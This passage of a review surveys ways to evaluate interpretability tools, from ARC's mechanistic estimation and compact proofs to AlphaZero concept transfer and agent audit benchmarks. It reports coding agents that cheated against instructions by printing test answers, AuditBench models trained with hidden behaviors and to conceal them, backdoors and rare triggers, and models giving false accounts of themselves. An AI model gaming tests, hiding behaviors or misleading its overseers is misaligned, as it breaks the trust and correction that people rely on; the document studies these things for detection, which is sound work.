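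Outside researchers made some progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that four of the units closely follow a simple function of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The function explains 99.2% of the variance in their activity. Another observed that the network becomes perfectly accurate if every number except the largest two is set to zero, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause its mistakes. Someone replying asked whether one of these analyses could become an estimate of accuracy, and noted that this would require deducing correlations from the weights instead of just observing them. None of the comments gives an estimate that competes with sampling.

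Nobody had publicly met the challenge by August 2026, when Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he was returning as the center's executive director. In the comments he wrote that the center "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A commenter replied that private code had already solved the 432-parameter network, computing an accuracy of 0.953019 from the weights, the same figure that sampling had given. The exact match is a reason for doubt, because sampling would need about 45 billion runs to be reliable to the sixth decimal place. It suggests that both figures came from the same set of runs.

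### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's optimism rests on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. In the rough version that the center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives first, every network design has an estimation program, and every setting of the weights $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights' length. Given $\theta$ and $\pi$, the program estimates the network's average output mechanistically, at least as accurately as sampling would in the same time.

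This version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. The center closes it by splitting the network's input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The program has to estimate the average output over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$, and the explanation is too short to list the answers for every $c$. In the second-largest task, for example, $c$ could be the first five numbers and $x$ the last five. If $M_\theta$ is the network, $G$ the program and $\varepsilon$ the error tolerance, the requirement is

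$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, and $G$ may take about as long as those runs.

The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the usual rule in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a simple argument from its weights suggests an average output of 0. A program estimating that average tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic program would answer 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001, because nothing known about the network's structure gives a reason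 to expect 1 on the other inputs. If the network does always output 1, the explanation has to give a structural reason for it.

Using known structure to estimate a probability can take far less computation than sampling. The center gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the chance of disaster is $10^{-18}$. Sampling would need around $10^{18}$ runs to detect it, but a program that uses the three conditions can estimate each one separately with roughly 3 million runs in total. Rare behavior like this is the main practical reason for the research. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

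In other cases, the best program can do little better than sampling. If an output depends on only ten of its input bits, with no other pattern, there are 1,024 cases to check, and a program with time to check half of them will be only slightly more accurate than sampling. The general conjecture is therefore only that a program can match sampling. The center expects much larger gains for trained networks because they have a lot of structure.

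Even if a good explanation exists, finding it may be impossible in practice. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer of the finished code learns anything except its inputs and outputs. A tool that sees only the final weights would fail on a network scrambled this way, much as it would on the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. The center proposes watching the network during training and building the explanation as the structure appears. It conjectures that this would take at most a constant factor longer than the training itself.

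### Wide networks with random weights

The center's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They set the weights at random and estimate the average of each output over normally distributed inputs.

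A single unit shows why this can work without running the network. If the unit's input $Z$ follows a standard normal distribution, calculus gives its average output exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(Z)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

Running the unit 10,000 times would give the same answer with a standard error of about 0.006.

In a whole network, the inputs to later layers are only approximately normal. Wu and colleagues track the difference using cumulants, a series of summary statistics. The lowest orders are the averages, variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The program starts with the cumulants of the network's inputs, calculates how each layer changes them, and uses the last layer's cumulants to estimate the average output. Tracking higher-order cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

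Wu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed depth, the time required to reach a typical squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ grows in proportion to $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of units in each layer. Sampling needs time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and errors that are small relative to the width, though they think it can be extended to other activation functions.

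The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using the average of about 17 billion runs as the true value. With four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. Scrambled Sobol sequences, which spread samples more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by only a factor of 1 to 10.

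The advantage was even larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much arithmetic, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because the center has not optimized the software. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance whether to compare operations or running time.

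The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling at this width. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on it using any technique. The networks in the first prize round had 32 layers of 256 units. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers made the networks for the next round wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, to give cumulant-based methods a better chance. That round closed in October 2026.

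A contestant who blogs as jamesrahenry found that the depth at which sampling overtakes the analytic approach depends on the network's width. The crossover came at about 24 layers for networks 64 units wide, and beyond 48 layers for networks 1,024 units wide. The exact depths probably depend on the version of each method and the computing budget, but the results agree with the theory that wider networks favor the analytic approach.

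### Why training makes the problem harder

In a wide random network, each unit adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so its input is close to normally distributed and low-order cumulants describe it well. Training doesn't preserve this, because it adjusts many weights together until they do something useful. A particular high-order cumulant can then matter more than all the low-order ones. There are too many high-order cumulants to track them all, but a program that drops them may miss what the network has learned.

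The center hopes to give the program advice about which ones to follow and to update that advice after every training step. It compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and updating the advice is the much harder inductive step. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical random draw from a more structured distribution. The advice would specify that distribution, and the program would treat everything else about the weights as random.

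In late 2025 the center reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the weights after that layer. This setup leaves out almost everything that makes trained networks interesting. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that, for turning structure into advice, the center doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a major warning sign.

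Another difficulty is that nobody has a formula for most real data, such as chest X-rays or questions to a chatbot, as Wu and colleagues do for their inputs. The center is willing to learn about the data from samples, as long as its analysis of the network remains mechanistic. It reasons that training may have shaped a network to look good to its developers, while nature is not subject to that pressure. It has spent little time on the details.

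### Explanations for a proof checker

Compact proofs also replace the human reader with a program, but they require certainty. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) study small transformers that find the largest number in a short list, and use explanations of these networks to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. An explanation scores well if the proof based on it takes little computation to check and the proven bound is close to the true accuracy.

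Both measures are necessary. Suppose the list contains four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A proof that runs the network on all $64^4$ lists, about 16.8 million, gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of how the network works. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is very short but useless. An explanation helps if it lets us prove a good bound without checking every list, for example by showing that one part of the network always attends most strongly to the largest number.

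Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that were more faithful to the network gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that many small errors with no apparent structure added up. A proof has to cover the case where they all push in the same harmful direction. If a calculation leaves out 1,000 terms of size 0.001, the worst-case total is 1, which may make the bound useless. If the terms are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their total will typically be about 0.03.

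The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) responds to this work, which the center supported. It proposes keeping the mathematical form of the explanation but giving up the guarantee. A mechanistic estimate may assume that the leftover terms are independent until someone points out a reason they aren't. This should make larger networks tractable, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the explanation misses a dependence. A proof can't be wrong in this way, so it is better for an evaluator who needs a guarantee and has a small enough network.

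### Whether a correct number counts as an explanation

A program could estimate a network's accuracy perfectly without helping anyone understand the network, and the center accepts this. *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because it is meant for an algorithm rather than a person. People get answers to questions about the network's behavior that they could have asked without the explanation, including some that sampling could never answer.

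A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what such an explanation would look like for a chess program. Christiano replied that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. It wouldn't teach a person the rules of chess, and it would never include a statement that the program was not trying to win. But if the program plays badly on purpose in certain positions, the predicted chance of winning should drop there, because the explanation has to include whatever mechanism makes trying to win effective.

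This reply is convincing for questions that someone can express as a number. If a hospital suspects that its pneumonia classifier relies on the brand of scanner, and can describe how images from another scanner differ, a good estimator could predict the classifier's accuracy on those images before the hospital buys that scanner. But somebody has to suspect this reliance first, so Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument for human explanations still applies.

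The contest also showed that a method can lower its error without explaining anything. According to jamesrahenry, two teams found that multiplying the standard formula's answer by about 0.992 made their results roughly three times better, and nobody could say why. The center seems to have anticipated such tricks, since it offered a separate prize, awarded at its own discretion, for the method that most improves understanding of the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) state that it is less interested in finely tuned constants or heavy use of sampling. That is sensible, but squared error measures only how good the estimate is, so a person still has to judge whether the method is mechanistic.

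The more serious objection is that the approach works only on networks that are tiny or untrained. The center doesn't dispute this, but Christiano answers that other interpretability methods can't explain the AlgZoo models either, and that the center's failure is obvious only because the center has a fairly precise standard for success. His point about standards is fair. The circuit-discovery methods in the previous section get excellent scores on models millions of times larger, but those scores measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, which is a much weaker requirement than predicting that behavior without running the model.

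It may not be possible to meet such a strict standard. Christiano describes the research as two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely to be right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network that produces the phenomenon. He puts the chance of achieving the center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

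An evaluator can use the squared-error test on any tool whose developers say it predicts a network's average behavior from the weights. The evaluator needs an input distribution to sample from, enough runs to establish the true average, and several retrained networks so that a lucky guess doesn't count. For the trained networks people use, sampling will almost certainly predict the average more accurately than these tools for now, except perhaps when the behavior is too rare for sampling to find.

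## Testing whether another model can use what a tool finds

In the Alignment Research Center's test, a program turns an explanation into a number. Evaluators can also give a tool's output to a second model, the reader, and measure whether the reader does better on a task that requires the feature.

Suppose a tool recovers the faint static that makes a classifier output "airplane". The evaluator gives the pattern to another program, which has to predict which of 1,000 new photographs the classifier will label "airplane". If the program is right 90% of the time with the pattern and 60% without it, the pattern contains information about the classifier, even though no person can see it. In general,

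$$\text{gain} = S_{\text{with the tool's output}} - S_{\text{without it}}$$

where $S$ is the reader's score on new cases. The test is machine-facing because the evaluator wants to know what the reader can do, rather than using it to imitate a human judge.

How much a tool's output helps depends on the model reading it as well as on the tool. The same output can improve a weak model's performance but add nothing for a strong model or one that can't use the output.

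### Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero

The most complete study of this kind uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025.

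They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps solve a task, and represent it as a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the network's activations. AlphaZero combines this network with a search through possible continuations, so for any position it has a preferred line of play and several weaker ones. The method compares them:

1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. This favors concepts that the program learned late in training.
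2. Take the preferred line from the search, along with weaker lines that branch off at different moves. Ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero considers about equally good.
3. Record the activations after each move $t$, writing $\mathbf{z}^+_t$ for the preferred line and $\mathbf{z}^-_{t,j}$ for a weaker line that branches off at move $j$.
4. Solve

$$\min \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^+_t \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^-_{t,j} \ \text{ for all } t, j$$

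The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong along the preferred line as along the weaker ones. Minimizing $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, favors a direction that involves few neurons. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so in practice they need a small margin. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequalities are reversed.

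To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games covered 7,857. In layer 23, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. These differences of 5% and 3% only hint that the two layers contain something extra. Evidence from another strong chess network also points to later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts such as control of the center from that network's early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%.

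A chess player can't use a direction in a layer with 16,384 neurons, so Schut and colleagues convert each direction into examples. They search for other positions, which they call prototypes, whose preferred and weaker lines satisfy the same inequalities. In one prototype, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as maneuvers that span the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

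### Teaching a network before teaching people

This method produces many directions, and some apply only to the position they came from. To filter them, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn each concept.

The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, a copy of the program saved partway through training. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest checkpoint that agreed with the finished program's top move on less than 20% of the prototypes. Such a student plays chess competently but rarely finds the moves that the concept calls for. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Some may have been removed because a student failed to learn them, and others because no checkpoint played well enough while still missing most of the concept's moves.

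The researchers split the prototypes at random into training and test sets. They then trained the student to bring its move probabilities on the training positions closer to the teacher's, and measured how often it picked the teacher's top move on the test positions. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

| Student trained on | Tested on | What the condition measures |
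|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of the concept | New prototypes | Whether the student learned to handle such positions |
| Prototypes of the concept | Random positions | Whether its chess improved in general |
| Random positions | Prototypes | Whether any examples of good play would have worked |
| Random positions | Random positions | How much ordinary practice helps |

Students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

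The student could still have learned something that grandmasters already know. Schut and colleagues therefore added a separate test of novelty. They took the main directions of variation in the activations from human games, $\mathbf{u}^h_i$, and from AlphaZero's games, $\mathbf{u}^a_i$, and compared how well each set could reconstruct the concept:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}^h_i\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}^a_i\Big\rVert^2$$

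The score is positive when AlphaZero's games give the better reconstruction. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that remained after the first filter. Out of 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty test compares only games, so an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom have a chance to use could pass.

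Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and assigned each one a different set of three or four concepts. The grandmasters first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterward |
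|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but it is at least 0.3 when calculated from the published counts with each concept treated as one observation. The gain is then no more than about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still reasonable evidence of improvement.

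The trial is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions for the same length of time. Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and acknowledge that the solutions may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to this priming.

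Running the tests in this order made the trial feasible. The grandmasters had time for only 13 concepts, and if those had been drawn at random from the original candidates, on average only 0.3 of them would have passed the first filter. Starting with human judges would also have favored concepts that people already recognized. Nobody had to name a concept at any stage, and the grandmasters were needed only to test whether people could learn the concepts too, which the student network could not show.

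The disadvantage is that nobody knows how many of the rejected concepts a grandmaster could have learned. A student that shares AlphaZero's design may easily learn some concepts that people find hard, and vice versa. The human trial could have measured this loss by including a few rejected concepts. That would also have helped with the priming problem, because priming should improve results on rejected concepts too.

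### Agents that read a printed model

The chess student learned through changes to its weights. A language model can instead read a tool's output as text, which takes much less compute to test.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, apply this to agents that analyze data. They study regression models, which predict a number from a table of data, rather than the internals of a neural network. They argue that existing interpretable models produce output designed for people, often with charts that are hard for agents to use. They measure how well an agent can work out a model's behavior from the text it prints alone.

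In one test, the data follow the rule $y = 3x_0 + 2x_1$ plus noise, with an irrelevant third variable $x_2$. A fitted linear model might print "y = 2.98\*x0 + 1.97\*x1 + 0.03\*x2 + 0.01". A language model sees only this text and must predict the fitted model's output when $x_0 = 2$ and the other variables are zero. A program checks whether the reply is within a tolerance of the correct answer, 5.97. The 200 tests also include tasks such as ranking the variables by importance, finding the input that would produce a given output, and simulating rules with thresholds or interactions. The score is the share of tests passed.

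Singh and colleagues then had coding agents write new kinds of regression model, trying to improve both this score and accuracy on 65 datasets. Nine runs produced 467 models. The most accurate existing model, TabPFN, had an average accuracy rank of 0.16 (0 is best and 1 is worst) but passed only 17% of the tests. One of the new models, HingeEBM, had a rank of 0.19 and passed 71%, slightly more than ordinary linear regression, which is much less accurate.

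The coding agents could see 43 of the tests while they worked, and some cheated, against their instructions, by writing models whose printed text included the answers. Singh and colleagues found this by comparing scores on those 43 tests with scores on the 157 they had held back, where these models did much worse. Without the held-back tests, these models would have looked like the most readable ones.

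They also tested whether the new models help with real work, using 13 data analysis questions that experts had already answered. Another language model scored each agent's analysis against the experts' for correctness, completeness and clarity. They ran two more conditions with the same prompt wording but an existing package in place of the new one, to check that the benefit didn't come just from recommending a particular package. The table shows the change in score compared with standard tools.

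| Agent | With the new models | With existing packages |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | +72.5% | −1.8% and +2.1% |
| Copilot, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +47.0% | −2.4% and +3.4% |
| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 | +32.3% | – |
| Codex, using GPT-5.3 | +7.9% | +2.7% and +2.8% |

This is good evidence that agents can use the printed text, but weaker evidence that the text is faithful to the model. HingeEBM, for example, prints a single slope for each variable but predicts with a more complicated function. The simplification helps an agent answer quickly and is usually close enough to pass, but an agent that trusted it near a bend in the function would be wrong. To test faithfulness, an evaluator should include inputs for which the printed text and the real model give different predictions.

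Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures readability for people, and they leave that to future user studies. A score of 71% therefore measures only how useful a model is to a language model.

### Agents that audit a model

An audit benchmark gives an agent a network with a planted fault and compares the agent's success with and without a particular tool. It resembles the trojan benchmarks, but the agent decides what to try and must describe the fault in words.

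Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behavior into some models with example conversations and into others with fictional documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to disclose the behavior when asked. The stricter one, KTO, explicitly penalizes disclosures.

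The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can always chat with the target, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and a language model decides whether any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target in each condition.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
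| None | 35.5% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, having it write the user's next message, or having it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three methods, with another model generating many varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester, with its default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

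Each figure comes from 896 runs, so the first two rows are effectively equal. The large gains come from methods that do not use the network's internals.

Tools that use the target's activations had mixed results. These included SAEs, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. On targets trained on documents and given the milder training against disclosure, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets trained on conversations, it stayed at about 34%. On targets that had undergone KTO, these tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. An evaluator who tested only the first group would have wrongly concluded that the tools also help on the other two.

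SAEs had little effect overall but helped in one case. One target, trained on documents, was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs without the SAE and in eight with it. The SAE's latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about policy. But the agent found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting methods. This target was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to adjust their tools, so the result may be better than it would be for a new target.

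The tool-to-agent gap is Sheshadri and colleagues' term for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it. In two-thirds of runs, agents with the plain-text tool never used it. Agents with Petri's transcripts put about a third as many questions of their own to the target, and often pursued suspicions from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. For a target that cheats on coding tests, the SAE showed latents about the format of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

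A low success rate can come from the tool or from the agent. To separate these causes, Sheshadri and colleagues also gave each tool's output directly to a model in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses. In a further check, a model that knew the correct answer judged whether each piece of output pointed to it. If the output contains good evidence and the agent still fails, the developer should improve how the agent uses the tool before giving up on it.

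A benchmark that uses a text-reading agent may still be unsuitable for features without names. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator written labels for the SAE's latents, and removed latents that a language model classified as low-level, along with any group of latents that had no common theme. The raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, and they regard incoherent groups as likely noise. But this filter, like one based on label scores, would probably remove the entropy latents. The hidden behaviors can also all be described in a sentence. The chess study avoided this restriction by giving its student positions and moves without descriptions.

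### When the reader succeeds for another reason

A strong reader may not need the tool. AuditBench's investigator found one behavior, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs just by chatting, so no tool could have improved that result much. In the data analysis study, the agent with the highest initial scores gained the least. Evaluators can control for this by running the same reader without the tool, on the same computing budget, and by including some tasks that it usually fails. They need to repeat the comparison whenever they switch to a better reader, because the gain for Haiku 4.5 may not apply to a current model.

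A reader may also remember the published answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, studied this with an agent that explains circuits. They gave it the components of six circuits that researchers had already analyzed, including the one that completes "When Mary and John went to the store". Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between tokens. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, designed experiments to find out what each component does, then grouped components with similar functions. GPT-5 compared the agent's explanations with the published ones.

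The agent appeared competitive with the human researchers. But a simpler system did about as well, using the same language model to answer in one pass from a fixed set of experimental results. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, and the better-designed experiments among them did not count toward its score.

When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for the Mary and John task without giving it any evidence, it listed the exact attention heads and their published functions. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering them. Claude's memory of the circuit was easy to miss because during the analysis it didn't mention recognizing the task, mostly used different terms from the original study, and still made mistakes. For another circuit, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one without any experiments.

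To find out how much the agent depended on the evidence, they mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled version of it:

$$\text{evidence shown} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy hardly changed with $\alpha$ at 0.7 or below but dropped substantially above that, so memory alone can't explain the original score. But Claude may have relied partly on memory when the evidence matched it, and stopped only when the evidence became nonsense. A better control uses networks whose mechanism nobody has published. An evaluator could train one in the style of InterpBench, using a program written after the reader's training data ended.

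The published answer can also be wrong. Researchers had described one attention head in a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this would have lost points for disagreeing with the published answer.

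They propose a score that doesn't use published explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They exchange the weights that determine where a head looks (KQ) separately from the weights that determine what it copies (OV), and define the distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ as

$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\Big)$$

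where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the exchange changes the model's next-token probabilities. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the researchers' groups for the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, the one-pass system's averaged −0.08, and random groups averaged −0.28.

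Nobody has to name a function to compute this score, so it would work for heads that do something people have no word for. But it checks only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly and described every group wrongly would score just as well as one that described them correctly. The score also agrees poorly with the researchers' groups in one of the five circuits tested. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

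A model can also learn from examples without learning the feature used to select them. The chess student received only positions and good moves, never the direction $\mathbf{v}$. Even on random positions, students trained on prototypes did better than students trained on random positions, which suggests that the prototypes were partly just better training examples. Perhaps they contained unusually clear plans, which would help any student.

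The control for this is a decoy with the same form as the real output. For the chess study, that would mean choosing positions with a random direction, or with the direction for a different concept, and training the student in the same way. Schut and colleagues say that a random direction would bring no improvement, but their four conditions compare prototypes only with random positions. For the static example, the decoy would be an equally faint pattern that has no effect on the classifier. The evaluator then reports

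$$\text{gain over decoy} = S_{\text{with the real output}} - S_{\text{with the decoy}}$$

The existing packages in the data analysis study served a similar purpose, and in that case the real output clearly won.

### Models that teach people

A reader that has learned a feature might also be able to teach it to others. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should help people understand them through conversation. In this approach, the model keeps track of what a person knows and uses this to decide what to explain next, while the person gradually learns how the model behaves. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, which examine the network's internals without the model's active participation.

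The chess trial shows why this might help. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's preferred lines but couldn't ask why their own move was worse, and Schut and colleagues suggest letting players test their ideas against the program. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduce a new word for one of its own concepts, and set puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. They argue that without something like this, people will fall further behind models as they improve.

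Their test for whether a person has learned a machine concept doesn't require anyone to put the concept into words. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of the concept for an input $x$, such as whether a certain neuron is active or whether a chess concept applies to a position. After the conversation, the person predicts the value for $n$ new inputs, and the score is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{c}_i = f(x_i)]$$

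where $\hat{c}_i$ is the person's prediction. If nobody can compute $f$, the evaluator has to measure something further removed, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up.

The main objection is that the method relies on a model's account of itself, which may be false. The model might mislead people deliberately, or it might not know why it behaves as it does, just as a native speaker can use a language fluently without being able to state its grammar. Kim and colleagues accept both points. AuditBench has examples of both kinds of false account. Its target models rarely disclose their planted behavior after being trained not to, and when Sheshadri and colleagues steered them toward honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

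Kim and colleagues reply that most advanced models in 2025 were not consistently and severely deceptive, so people should use the opportunity to learn from them. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend inspective methods instead. They also suggest combining inspection with questioning, by asking a model to explain itself while changing its activations and checking whether its explanations fit the effects. When a model doesn't know the reason for its behavior, they hope a person's questions can help both of them work it out.

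The objection rules out treating the conversation itself as evidence about the model. It is weaker against using the method to teach people, as long as the evaluator scores their predictions of $f$, computed from the network, and not their agreement with the model's explanation. Someone who learned a false rule would then make wrong predictions, but only if the test includes cases where the false rule and the true one differ. For example, a model that behaves badly only in rare situations could teach a rule that is correct for every ordinary input, and a person who learned it would get a perfect score on a random sample.

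The evaluator also needs to know whether the conversation taught people anything beyond the examples in it. A second group could see the same inputs and values of $f$ without any explanation. If both groups predict equally well, people learned from the examples, and the model's explanation of itself didn't help.

Trials with human learners would be expensive and hard to repeat because conversations vary so much between people. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of the human learners during development. The results would then need to be checked against results from people.
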